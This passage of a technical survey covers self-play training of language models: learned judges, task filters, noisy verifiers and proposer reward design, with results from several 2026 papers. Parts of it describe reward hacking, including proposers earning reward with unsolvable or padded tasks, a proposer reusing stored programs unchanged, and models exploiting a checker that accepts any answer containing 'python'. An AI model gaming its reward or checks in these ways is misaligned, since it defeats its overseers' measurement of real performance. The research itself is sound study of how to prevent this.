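The researchers added three safeguards. The judge votes several times on each item, it also trains on examples with known labels and on recent answers where its votes were lopsided, and a penalty discourages yes votes on responses that failed as a whole. The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions:

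| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None: the starting model | 0 | 73.9 |
| The solver itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| The solver itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 500 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 500 | 85.0 |
| Rule-based checks | 500 | 88.9 |

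Freezing the judge avoided the collapse but brought no improvement, so this model's marking was too poor for it to learn from. The safeguards gained about three points, partly because of the labelled examples, which are outside information. The best version trained for only 100 steps, whereas the unprotected loop fell by nearly 19 points over 400, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would hold for that long.

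### Preferences from how an answer was made

Two systems from 2026 rank a pair of answers in advance, based on how each was produced, instead of asking the model which is better.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge altogether. The proposer writes a request $q$ and a short hint $h$. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, and DPO then trains the solver to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the request. The proposer's reward measures how much the hint lowers the probability of the original answer's words $a_1, \dots, a_T$:

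$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

A large $\delta$ means that the hint would have led the solver to write a different answer, but not necessarily a better one, since a misleading hint can change an answer just as much. Before DPO, the system discards the half of the pairs with the largest $\delta$, partly because a hint that gives away the answer also produces a large $\delta$. This filter made little difference to the average score, which was 34.96 with it and 34.65 without.

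Over two rounds, the average of chat, instruction-following and mathematics scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This shows that a loop can slightly improve a model without a judge or a vote, but two rounds are little evidence of whether the gains would continue.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The proposer and solver start as copies of one base model, while the judge is a separate reward model. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly, with a penalty for repetition. In each iteration, the proposer trains for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8.

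The judge learns from two kinds of pair:

- **The solver's answer over the proposer's answer to the same task.** Only the solver has trained to answer tasks, so its answer should be better.
- **An answer built from parts over one written in a single attempt.** The proposer splits the task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. This answer should be more complete than the solver's direct one.

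If $J$ is the judge's score, $y^+$ the answer labelled better and $y^-$ the other, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.31 when scores of 2 and 1 are in the right order and 1.31 when they are in the wrong order. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't reward the judge for scoring every answer higher. The judge also shares no weights with the solver. Together these features prevent always-yes collapse, but not the failure in Zhou's experiment, where the answers themselves became more convincing.

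### Ten iterations of J-Zero

With Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero improved at every iteration up to the tenth, the last one reported. It gained 9.47 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on open-ended ones, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at iteration 2. The table gives each method's best scores:

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
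| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero without pairs built from subtasks | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero without solver-over-proposer pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Full J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero's mathematics scores are better evidence of improvement than its open-ended scores, because mathematics answers can be checked. J-Zero raised the average over seven mathematics tests from 44.3 to 51.2, which more persuasive writing would not explain. Language models scored all the open-ended tests, and about two-thirds of the gain there comes from AlpacaEval alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training against a judge can produce high scores from stronger judges, and on one of these benchmarks, without better answers.

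The fixed-judge version kept pace with the full system for about three iterations and then levelled off. It still gained 7.8 points on checkable tasks, compared with 9.5 for the full system. Training the judge thus added 1.7 points on checkable tasks, and it added 4.4 on open-ended ones. When the judge was a smaller model, training it added only 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones. The results also depend on the solver, since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained just 1.9 and 0.4 points, respectively.

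### What takes the place of an outside check

J-Zero already had most of its advantage over R-Zero on checkable tasks when its judge was fixed. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI systems. So although J-Zero uses no outside tasks or answers during self-play, it starts with a good deal of outside judgement, which R-Zero and G-Zero lack. This makes the fixed-judge version at least partly grounded.

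The pairs add a different kind of constraint, because the researchers chose the rule that orders them and the judge's errors cannot change that order. But the rule doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. If the solver and proposer both get a mathematics problem wrong, the solver's answer still counts as the better one.

Chu and colleagues checked the rule by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-proposer labels at first, and later with about 66%. For the pairs built from subtasks, agreement was 21.1% in the first iteration, passed 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70–80%. Training used equal numbers of both kinds, so Claude agreed with about 55% of the labels in the first iteration, which is close to chance. The judge still improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, from 92.6% to 94.0%. Its largest gains were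 on pairs where the better answer was the plainer one, which is evidence that it was not only learning to reward polish.

Ten iterations amount to 150 training steps for the solver. Shafayat and colleagues' voting run improved for 400 to 600 steps before it collapsed, so J-Zero might also collapse with longer training. The J-Zero researchers also stopped each method when either average first fell, so their results would not show a later recovery by R-Zero or G-Zero.

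A longer run would have to keep raising scores on rule-checked problems for several hundred more steps, well past the point where the fixed judge levels off. It would also have to measure how many wrong answers the judge accepts, as Zhou did, because reward can rise while accuracy stays flat. Agreement with the solver-over-proposer labels would need to stay clearly above half, since the gap between the two roles has been narrowing as tasks get harder. The judge would have to start from the same base model as the solver, without the human preferences in Skywork-Reward-V2, to show that an ungrounded loop can keep improving the solver.

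## Filtering which proposed tasks enter training

The checkers described so far, from the Python interpreter to J-Zero's reward model, are used to grade answers. A self-play loop also needs a task filter, because proposers write programs that crash, ambiguous questions, and exercises the solver has already mastered. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues argue that a loop's stability depends mainly on the filter and much less on the rewards. Their experiments come closest to testing grounding directly, because they switch it on and off separately for the filter, the proposer and the solver.

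### Validity and difficulty

Some filters test whether a task is valid, meaning that it is well formed and has a definite answer. In AZR, Zhao and colleagues use the same interpreter to reject faulty programs and to grade answers. Liu, Belli and colleagues, whose agents practise in simulated homes and apps, accept a task only if the proposer submitted it in writing, no subtask is redundant, and every app or object it names appears in the proposer's own run. The last condition would exclude a task about a microwave the proposer never touched.

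Other filters test difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that keeps a verified problem only if the solver gets it right in some, but not all, of eight attempts. If the solver's chance of success is $q$, the problem passes with probability

$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

This is 99% when $q$ is 0.5, 34% when $q$ is 0.95 and 8% when $q$ is 0.99. So the filter admits fewer tasks as the solver improves, even if the proposer keeps writing the same kind of task.

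Proposed tasks need both a validity test and a difficulty test. A program that always returns 1 is valid, but the solver learns nothing from it. A program that randomly returns one of two values has no definite answer, but it easily passes a difficulty test because a guess is right half the time.

### Seven combinations

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps. The solver had to predict a program's output. In each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 8 proposer prompts and made 16 attempts at each of 8 stored tasks.

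The filter, the solver's reward and the proposer's reward each had the two settings described earlier. The filter either ran an execution check like AZR's or was off. The solver's reward came from either the executor's output or the agreement share. The proposer's reward was one minus the solve rate, measured against either the executor's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language that the model had not seen in pretraining. The language has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every expression either returns a single integer or fails. For example, `ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y))` returns x − y if x is greater than y and x times y otherwise. The filter for this language tested each expression on all 25 pairs of integers from −2 to 2 and rejected it if it failed on any of them. It would reject `DIV(x, y)`, which fails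 when y is 0.

The table gives accuracy on held-out output prediction:

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
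| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solver learned in every run with the filter, but training collapsed in every run without it. The same difference appeared on tests of predicting inputs and writing code. With the filter on, replacing the executor's check with agreement among the solver's answers lowered the score by only four points.

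The toy-language scores are less clear. The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter on are only about twice that. One unfiltered run scored 0.58, close to the 0.60 of a filtered run. Pu and colleagues report one run of each combination they tested, so the table does not show how much scores would vary between repeated runs. They did not test the eighth combination, an ungrounded proposer and a grounded solver with the filter on.

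### False consensus and ambiguous programs

The unfiltered Python runs collapsed in two ways, depending on the solver's reward.

Solvers rewarded for agreement fell into the false consensus that majority voting can produce. Pu and colleagues measured it by subtracting accuracy from the average agreement reward. This gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Faulty tasks came to earn more reward than sound ones, because a solver can most easily settle on a shared answer when no correct answer competes with it. Low reward therefore did not limit the effect of faulty tasks on training.

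With the filter on, the gap stayed near zero under the same reward. This is probably because a deterministic program has one correct output, while mistakes in tracing it tend to produce different wrong outputs, so the most common answer is usually correct.

Grounded solvers collapsed because of ambiguous programs, such as those mentioned earlier that turn a set of words into a list. Even a solver that understands such a program has to guess the order of the list, and training rewards guesses that happen to match the executor's run. Without the filter, the training pool filled with these programs and others whose output depended on side effects or on how Python displays decimals.

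The proposer's reward probably made this worse. In AZR, the proposer receives zero reward for a task if the solver fails all eight attempts. The formula Pu and colleagues give has no such exception, so the proposer receives close to the maximum reward for an unpredictable program. They conclude that no reward they tested could stabilise an unfiltered loop, but they tested none that gave zero reward for unsolvable tasks.

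### The filter is an executor too

Pu and colleagues emphasise that a strict filter was enough to keep even the agreement-rewarded solver stable, although that solver's reward never used a correct answer. The filter still grounded this loop, because it ran every proposed program and rejected those that failed. The only fully ungrounded loops in the table, with both roles' rewards ungrounded and the filter off, collapsed in both languages.

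The experiment therefore shows that an executor can be nearly as useful for screening tasks as for marking answers. This matters because in some domains it is easy to test whether a problem is well posed but hard to find its answer. The experiment does not show that a self-play loop can work without outside checks.

It also doesn't show that valid tasks are always enough. Voting eventually collapsed even on human-written problems with definite answers, after 400 to 600 steps in Shafayat and colleagues' case. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 700 steps, but each step covered only 8 solver tasks, so a longer run might have collapsed too.

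Results from the toy language complicate the other half of their conclusion, that no reward is sufficient without a filter. Grounded solvers trained there without a filter did not collapse, scoring 0.50 and 0.58 against a baseline of 0.53, although they did not clearly learn anything. Pu and colleagues explain that the toy interpreter acts as a built-in filter because its outputs are never ambiguous. But the solvers rewarded for agreement used the same interpreter and still fell to 0.38 and 0.18, so unambiguous outputs do not prevent collapse under every reward.

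Expressions that fail are a better explanation. A division by zero has no whole-number output to match, so a grounded solver should earn nothing on any of its 16 attempts, and the task has almost no effect on training. The agreement reward still favours the most common answer to such a task, which pushes the solver towards agreeing on an answer when none is correct. The solver's reward therefore decided the outcome in the unfiltered toy language.

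### Whether a grounded proposer speeds collapse

Pu and colleagues describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", the paper's most surprising claim. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run with a grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps than the run with an ungrounded one. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easiest for the solver to reach a false consensus.

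The evidence is a difference in speed between two single runs that ended at nearly the same values, 0.002 and 0.007. In the toy language, the final scores support the opposite conclusion. The solver kept an accuracy of 0.38 with the grounded proposer but only 0.18 with the ungrounded one. That difference is about four standard errors, so test sampling is unlikely to explain it, but variation between training runs still could.

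The proposed mechanism also fits poorly with the filtered runs. The filter admits only clean programs, so if clean programs sped up false consensus, the filter should have harmed the solver rewarded for agreement. Instead, that solver reached 0.67 with either proposer. The paradox may be real, but confirming it would require repeated runs and a direct measurement of how clean each proposer's programs were.

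### Letting some invalid tasks through

Pu and colleagues next weakened the filter so that it admitted every valid task to the pool and each invalid task with probability $\varepsilon$. They tested the fully ungrounded rewards at seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 100%.

A leak rate does not by itself give the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a fraction $v$ of proposals are valid, invalid tasks make up

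$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-v)}{v + \varepsilon(1-v)}$$

of the tasks that enter. Suppose the proposer writes 100 tasks, 50 of them valid, and the leak is 40%. All 50 valid tasks enter along with 20 invalid ones, so 29% of the new tasks are invalid. If only 10 of the 100 are valid, 36 invalid ones join them, and the share is 78%.

| Leak rate | 90% of proposals valid | 50% valid | 10% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
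| 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 40% | 4% | 29% | 78% |

$v$ can change during training. The ungrounded proposer gets more reward when fewer of the solver's attempts match its claimed output, and few will match if the real output is unpredictable. Training on such tasks can make the proposer write more of them, which lowers $v$ and makes the pool worse even if the leak rate stays the same. The pool holds up to 16,384 tasks, and each batch mixes recent tasks with older ones, so a bad task can also reappear in many batches.

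Accuracy on held-out output prediction fell only slightly at low leak rates, from 0.674 with no leak to 0.668 at 5% and 0.651 at 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. The collapse therefore begins somewhere between 20% and 40%. There was only one run at each rate and none in between, so the results don't narrow the range further.

A broader average over several kinds of test hid the collapse. At the 40% leak, this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had almost completely lost the skill it was practising. The average fell below 0.313 only at a 70% leak.

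The training data gave a much earlier signal. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Pu and colleagues interpret this as the first stage of collapse, in which the solver's consensus diverges from the correct answers. The rise may partly reflect invalid tasks in the pool. Any answer to a task with no definite output counts as wrong, so these tasks can widen the gap even if the solver has not changed. If they made up 31% of the pool, the solver's attempts always agreed on them, and the gap on valid tasks stayed at 0.16, the average gap would be about 0.42. A rising gap is still a useful warning, but it could mean either a worse pool or a worse solver.

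A 5% leak from the beginning of training did no visible harm. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps before a 5% leak was introduced. That run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, against 0.686 for the strict run. Leaks may do more damage late in training, when few valid tasks enter. Alternatively, single runs may vary a lot, in which case the 5% results cannot show whether a small leak is safe.

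### Noisy checkers on fixed tasks

Other researchers have measured how many errors reinforcement learning tolerates when the tasks do not change. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe a checker by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference is Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

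A perfect checker has $J = 1$, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has $J = 0$. If $p$ is the solver's probability of giving a wrong answer, their simplest model of GRPO gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when $J$ is above zero and more common when it is below. In theory, a noisy checker with $J$ above zero only slows learning, and the solver eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect one.

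Rad and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 10,239 programming problems. They flipped correct verdicts at random and averaged five runs for each setting. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training and the following shares after 1,410 steps:

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
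| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning. At equal $J$, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. The runs were too short to show whether noisy checkers eventually lead to the same accuracy.

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, an uninformative reward ($J = 0$) left the model about where it started. Pu and colleagues say in *Survive or Collapse* that ambiguous programs made the executor's reward uninformative, yet their unfiltered Python solvers fell from 0.14 to nearly zero, so something else must have caused the drop. One possible cause is the proposer, because a single network plays both roles, and training it to write ever less predictable programs could damage its ability to solve them.

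Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python exercises. For each problem, they reversed every test result across all 16 attempts with a set probability, the noise rate. Compared with clean training, the model's best score was 0.4 points lower at 20% noise, 2 at 30%, 8 at 40% and 30 at 50%. Pu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise, but Plesner and colleagues now say that their results do not establish a general threshold.

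The form of the noise explains much of this tolerance. Reversing a whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage. If $A$ is the clean advantage and $\varepsilon$ the chance of a reversal, the average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon A = (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update still has the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Plesner and colleagues also redraw the noise each time a problem appears in training, so later draws are likely to offset an earlier error. Flipping individual results at a rate of 10%, which scrambles the ranking within a group, gave a best score 3 to 4 points lower than reversing whole groups, though they ran that comparison only twice.

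Errors that stay attached to a task are harder to average out. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on wrong answers that the same model had produced. They first removed 16% of the supposedly wrong labels, most of them because the answers were correct. Replacing 10% of the correct labels with wrong ones lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The model received more reward from the wrong labels than from correct ones because the wrong labels matched mistakes it already tended to make.

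This is the closest fixed-task counterpart to a vote among the model's own answers. Even with every label wrong, the model did not collapse and did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Random labels did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy.

### Why a live loop tolerates less

Pu and colleagues compare their leak experiment with the threshold at $J = 0$. They treat the filter as a checker that accepts every valid task and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of invalid ones, which gives $J = 1 - \varepsilon$. At a 40% leak, $J$ is 0.6 but the loop still collapses, so they conclude that self-play needs a $J$ well above zero.

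But their $J$ measures how well the filter separates valid tasks from invalid ones, while Rad and colleagues' $J$ measures how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. The two can have opposite signs. The word puzzle from earlier is valid and would pass any filter, but most attempts at it share a wrong answer. The agreement reward gives each right attempt 0.25 and the wrong ones 0.54 on average. The difference, −0.29, is the equivalent of $J$ for a graded reward. The collapse at a 40% leak may therefore be an ordinary case of the $J$ for answers falling below zero.

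There is still good reason to expect a live loop to tolerate fewer errors than training on fixed tasks. The share of bad problems in a fixed set doesn't depend on the solver's behavior, but in a loop the proposer can learn to write more of them, and its reward can encourage this. If a filter lets through 40% of invalid tasks, they can grow from 29% of the pool to 78% without any change in the filter.

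A loop can also turn accidental errors into ones that the model exploits. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that the kind of error mattered more than how often it occurred. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but when a model could learn to get wrong answers accepted, training plateaued or collapsed, sometimes from a low initial error rate. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" left the model at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

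Only the solver can find such a weakness in the checker when tasks are fixed, but in self-play the proposer may also find it by writing tasks on which the checker fails. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift as the model and its checker change together, and leave experiments on this to future work.

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of the proposer-solver loop. Pu and colleagues' leak experiment differed from the fixed-task studies in using both a live proposer and an agreement reward. A fair control would train the same solver with the same reward on a fixed pool in which 29% of tasks were invalid. If the solver stayed stable there but collapsed in the live loop, the proposer's feedback would be the cause.

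### Running out of tasks to admit

Even the best run in *Survive or Collapse*, with both rewards grounded and the filter on, stopped improving after about step 440. The solver learned quickly for about the first 160 steps, then more slowly, mostly by replaying stored tasks.

Pu and colleagues report that late in training with a strict filter, only about 0.7% of proposed tasks entered the pool. With 128 proposals per step, that is about one new task per step, so old tasks fill about seven of the eight places in the solver's batch. The 0.7% figure was measured with the leak experiment's ungrounded rewards, but it shows how scarce new tasks can become.

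Pu and colleagues say the other tasks were excluded because their difficulty for the current solver fell outside a set range, a condition missing from the paper's formal definition of the filter. The execution check was apparently not the cause. They also describe the problem as the proposer's limited capacity to invent new tasks. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a better reward might make new but easy programs harder, while the loop needs more variety if the proposer keeps writing variations of the same programs.

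Loosening the validity check did not help. The share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat at leak rates up to 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. The strict filter gave the highest scores late in training on both the output-prediction test and the mixed average.

This run used an executor to mark answers, screen tasks and set the proposer's reward, but it still levelled off within 700 steps. It did not collapse, but full grounding was not enough to sustain improvement in this 4-billion-parameter model. Pu and colleagues suggest designing a better curriculum or occasionally adding outside tasks, but they did not test either.

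## Rewarding the proposer for useful tasks

An executor can screen every task and grade every answer, as it does in the best run of *Survive or Collapse*, and the solver may still learn nothing. How much the solver learns depends on which tasks the proposer writes, and the proposer learns to write the tasks that earn it reward.

### Two reward curves

Most proposers earn a reward that depends only on the solve rate $s$. AZR uses $1-s$, with zero for tasks that the solver never gets right, and R-Zero uses $1-2|s-\tfrac12|$, with the agreement share in place of $s$. With eight attempts at each task, the two curves give:

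| Correct attempts out of 8 | $1-s$ | Curve peaking at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both curves give zero reward when the solver always fails or always succeeds. Foster, Sims and colleagues prove in *LILO* (2025) that most training methods learn nothing in these cases. Between these extremes, the curves rank tasks differently. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the most under $1-s$ but only a quarter of the maximum under the peaked curve.

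The peaked curve follows the strength of the training signal more closely, because the variance of pass-or-fail rewards within a group of attempts is $s(1-s)$, which is also largest at one half. The other curve favours harder tasks, at the expense of some of that signal. AZR and R-Zero differ in too many other ways for their results to show which curve works better.

### Earning the reward with useless tasks

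Neither curve depends on why the solver fails. For example, a program might square a ten-digit number, keep the middle ten digits, repeat this fifty times and return the remainder after division by 4. The program is deterministic, so it passes an execution check, but a solver that has to trace it in writing can only guess, and about a quarter of its guesses will be right. With eight attempts, the $1-s$ reward averages 0.65, almost exactly the highest average possible.

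If the program divides by 2 instead, half the guesses will be right, and the peaked curve averages 0.73, its maximum. Practice barely changes these odds, so the proposer could keep earning the reward indefinitely.

While developing AZR, Zhao and colleagues saw the proposer use a simpler trick. They wanted tasks to build on one another, so about half the time they told the proposer to write a program $f$ that used one to three stored programs. The proposer often returned the result of a stored program $g$ unchanged, making $f(g(x)) = g(x)$, so the new task was exactly as hard as the old one. The researchers saw no significant benefit from requiring stored programs and dropped the requirement. They suggest running the code and penalizing programs whose result equals $g(x)$, but a proposer could get around that by adding 1 to the result.

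A proposer can also earn reward by padding theorems with unnecessary claims. Take the theorem "for every whole number $n$, either $n$ is even, or $n^2$ is odd, or $n + 3 > 100$". The first two claims already cover every case, so the third only makes the statement longer. Theorems like this came to dominate a long self-play run that Bailey and colleagues carried out in Lean.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

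To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues built Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), which adds a guide alongside the proposer and solver. The guide is a language model that judges tasks, whereas the judges described earlier score answers.

The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems. They come from a public collection of problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, that earlier researchers had translated into Lean automatically. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that existing provers found easy, and those that a prover or GPT-5 mini found to be false. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

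1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a related, simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less. The proposer trains on the reward below.

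$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, but it is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

Relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion ranges from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

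Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75. With a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises, the guide's score is 6 and the reward is 4.5. If the conclusion were a string of unrelated "or" clauses, the reward would be zero. A tidy theorem unrelated to the target, with a relevance of 1 and a complexity of 0, would still receive a reward of 3. The formula therefore penalizes messy theorems more than irrelevant ones.

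The guide's judgments are ungrounded, but they operate inside a grounded loop. A bad judgment may discourage a useful theorem or encourage a dull one, but it cannot make an invalid proof count. Bailey and colleagues also freeze the guide's weights during self-play, so the guide cannot become more lenient as the solver changes.

At first, only about 55% of the guide's responses were in the required format, so the researchers trained it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini. They also read the proposer's theorems during a long test run and revised the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The guide's contribution therefore partly reflects human judgement about bad tasks.

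### How far SGS gets

The main run generated over 6 billion tokens and went through the target theorems more than 230 times. Bailey and colleagues measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets the solver had proved at least once. For comparison, they trained the same model on the targets alone, using the best of three reinforcement-learning methods.

Reinforcement learning alone never proved 1,346 of the theorems. SGS proved nearly 10% of these after 8 million generations, a count of model outputs that the researchers use to measure compute. This comparison favours SGS, because the 1,346 theorems are by definition the other method's failures, and that method's run lasted only 4 million generations. To compare where the methods were heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to the cumulative solve rate after $C$ generations:

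$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate, $C_{\text{mid}}$ sets the position of the rise, $B$ sets its steepness, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone.

The ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When the researchers refitted the main SGS curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and they advise caution about smaller differences. The 1.6-point gap is larger than that, but both ceilings are uncertain, and if their errors are independent and similar in size, the gap is only about one standard deviation. This estimate also excludes variation between repeated training runs. The version with the guide was ahead at every point in training, which is better evidence that the guide helps.

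Both fitted curves level off. Even with Lean checking every proof, SGS would leave about a third of the theorems unproved no matter how long it ran. Some of these theorems may be impossible to prove, because GPT-5 mini could have missed errors in the translation.

SGS proved more targets after 6.3 million generations than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model nearly 100 times larger, did with four attempts per target. But SGS had trained on the targets and used about 1,900 generations per target, including those spent on the proposer's theorems. The result shows how much a small model can gain from long training on a fixed set of problems, but it does not show that the small model is better at proving new theorems.

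### Removing the guide, the targets or the training

Bailey and colleagues also ran SGS with parts missing:

| Version | The proposer's theorems | Target theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Stay about as short and simple as the targets | Most |
| No guide | "Or" conclusions rise above 80%, and conclusions grow nearly tenfold | Slightly fewer |
| Proposer not trained | Useful ones become scarce | Fewer still, but more than with reinforcement learning alone |
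| No guide and no targets shown to the proposer | Many have a suitable difficulty | No more than with reinforcement learning alone |

Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have an "or" in the conclusion. In the version of SGS without a guide, the share among the proposer's theorems began to rise above this at about 4 million generations. From then on, the solver had many more new theorems of suitable difficulty to train on than in full SGS, but the extra training did not help it prove more targets. Joining several claims with "or" probably earns the proposer more reward because it raises the chance that at least one is true, while the solver still has to work out which one to prove.

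Most of the benefit came from showing the proposer the targets, the outside problems that the practice was aimed at, and the guide contributed less. With targets but no guide, SGS still clearly beat reinforcement learning alone. With neither, it gained nothing.

A frozen proposer keeps writing the same range of theorems, which the solver soon masters. Training then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. Leaving the proposer untrained reduced AZR's performance only slightly, but AZR's proposer and solver share weights, while those in SGS do not.

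Bailey and colleagues found that the solver trained increasingly often on theorems related to a target as it approached its first proof of that target. This could happen because the related theorems served as stepping stones, or because the solver was improving at that kind of theorem in general.

SGS closely resembles two other systems. STP, a 2025 system by Dong and Ma, also trains a proposer and solver in Lean, but its proposer starts from theorems that the solver has already proved. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on the same 3,323 theorems, SGS overtook it after about 1 million generations. GASP, a 2026 system by Jana and colleagues, uses hard "goalpost" problems to guide a proposer of programming tasks.

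### When the solver's answers stop varying

A collapse in the solver's entropy can also leave the proposer without a useful reward. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. When it collapses, the solver writes nearly the same proof in all eight attempts, so they tend to all succeed or all fail. Both reward curves above give the proposer no reward in either case.

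Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO. Solve rates concentrated at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

The researchers' own method trains the solver only on correct proofs of harder theorems, and the solver's entropy stayed stable when SGS used it. Entropy slowly fell when the solver trained by the same method on the targets alone, so a supply of new theorems seems to help keep the answers varied. The researchers suggest that CISPO could work if they added a reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A better checker would not prevent the loss of entropy, since Lean was already checking every proof.

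### Rewarding measured improvement

A more direct approach is to train the solver on the proposed tasks and see whether it improves. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SOAR. The researchers collected competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and kept half for testing.

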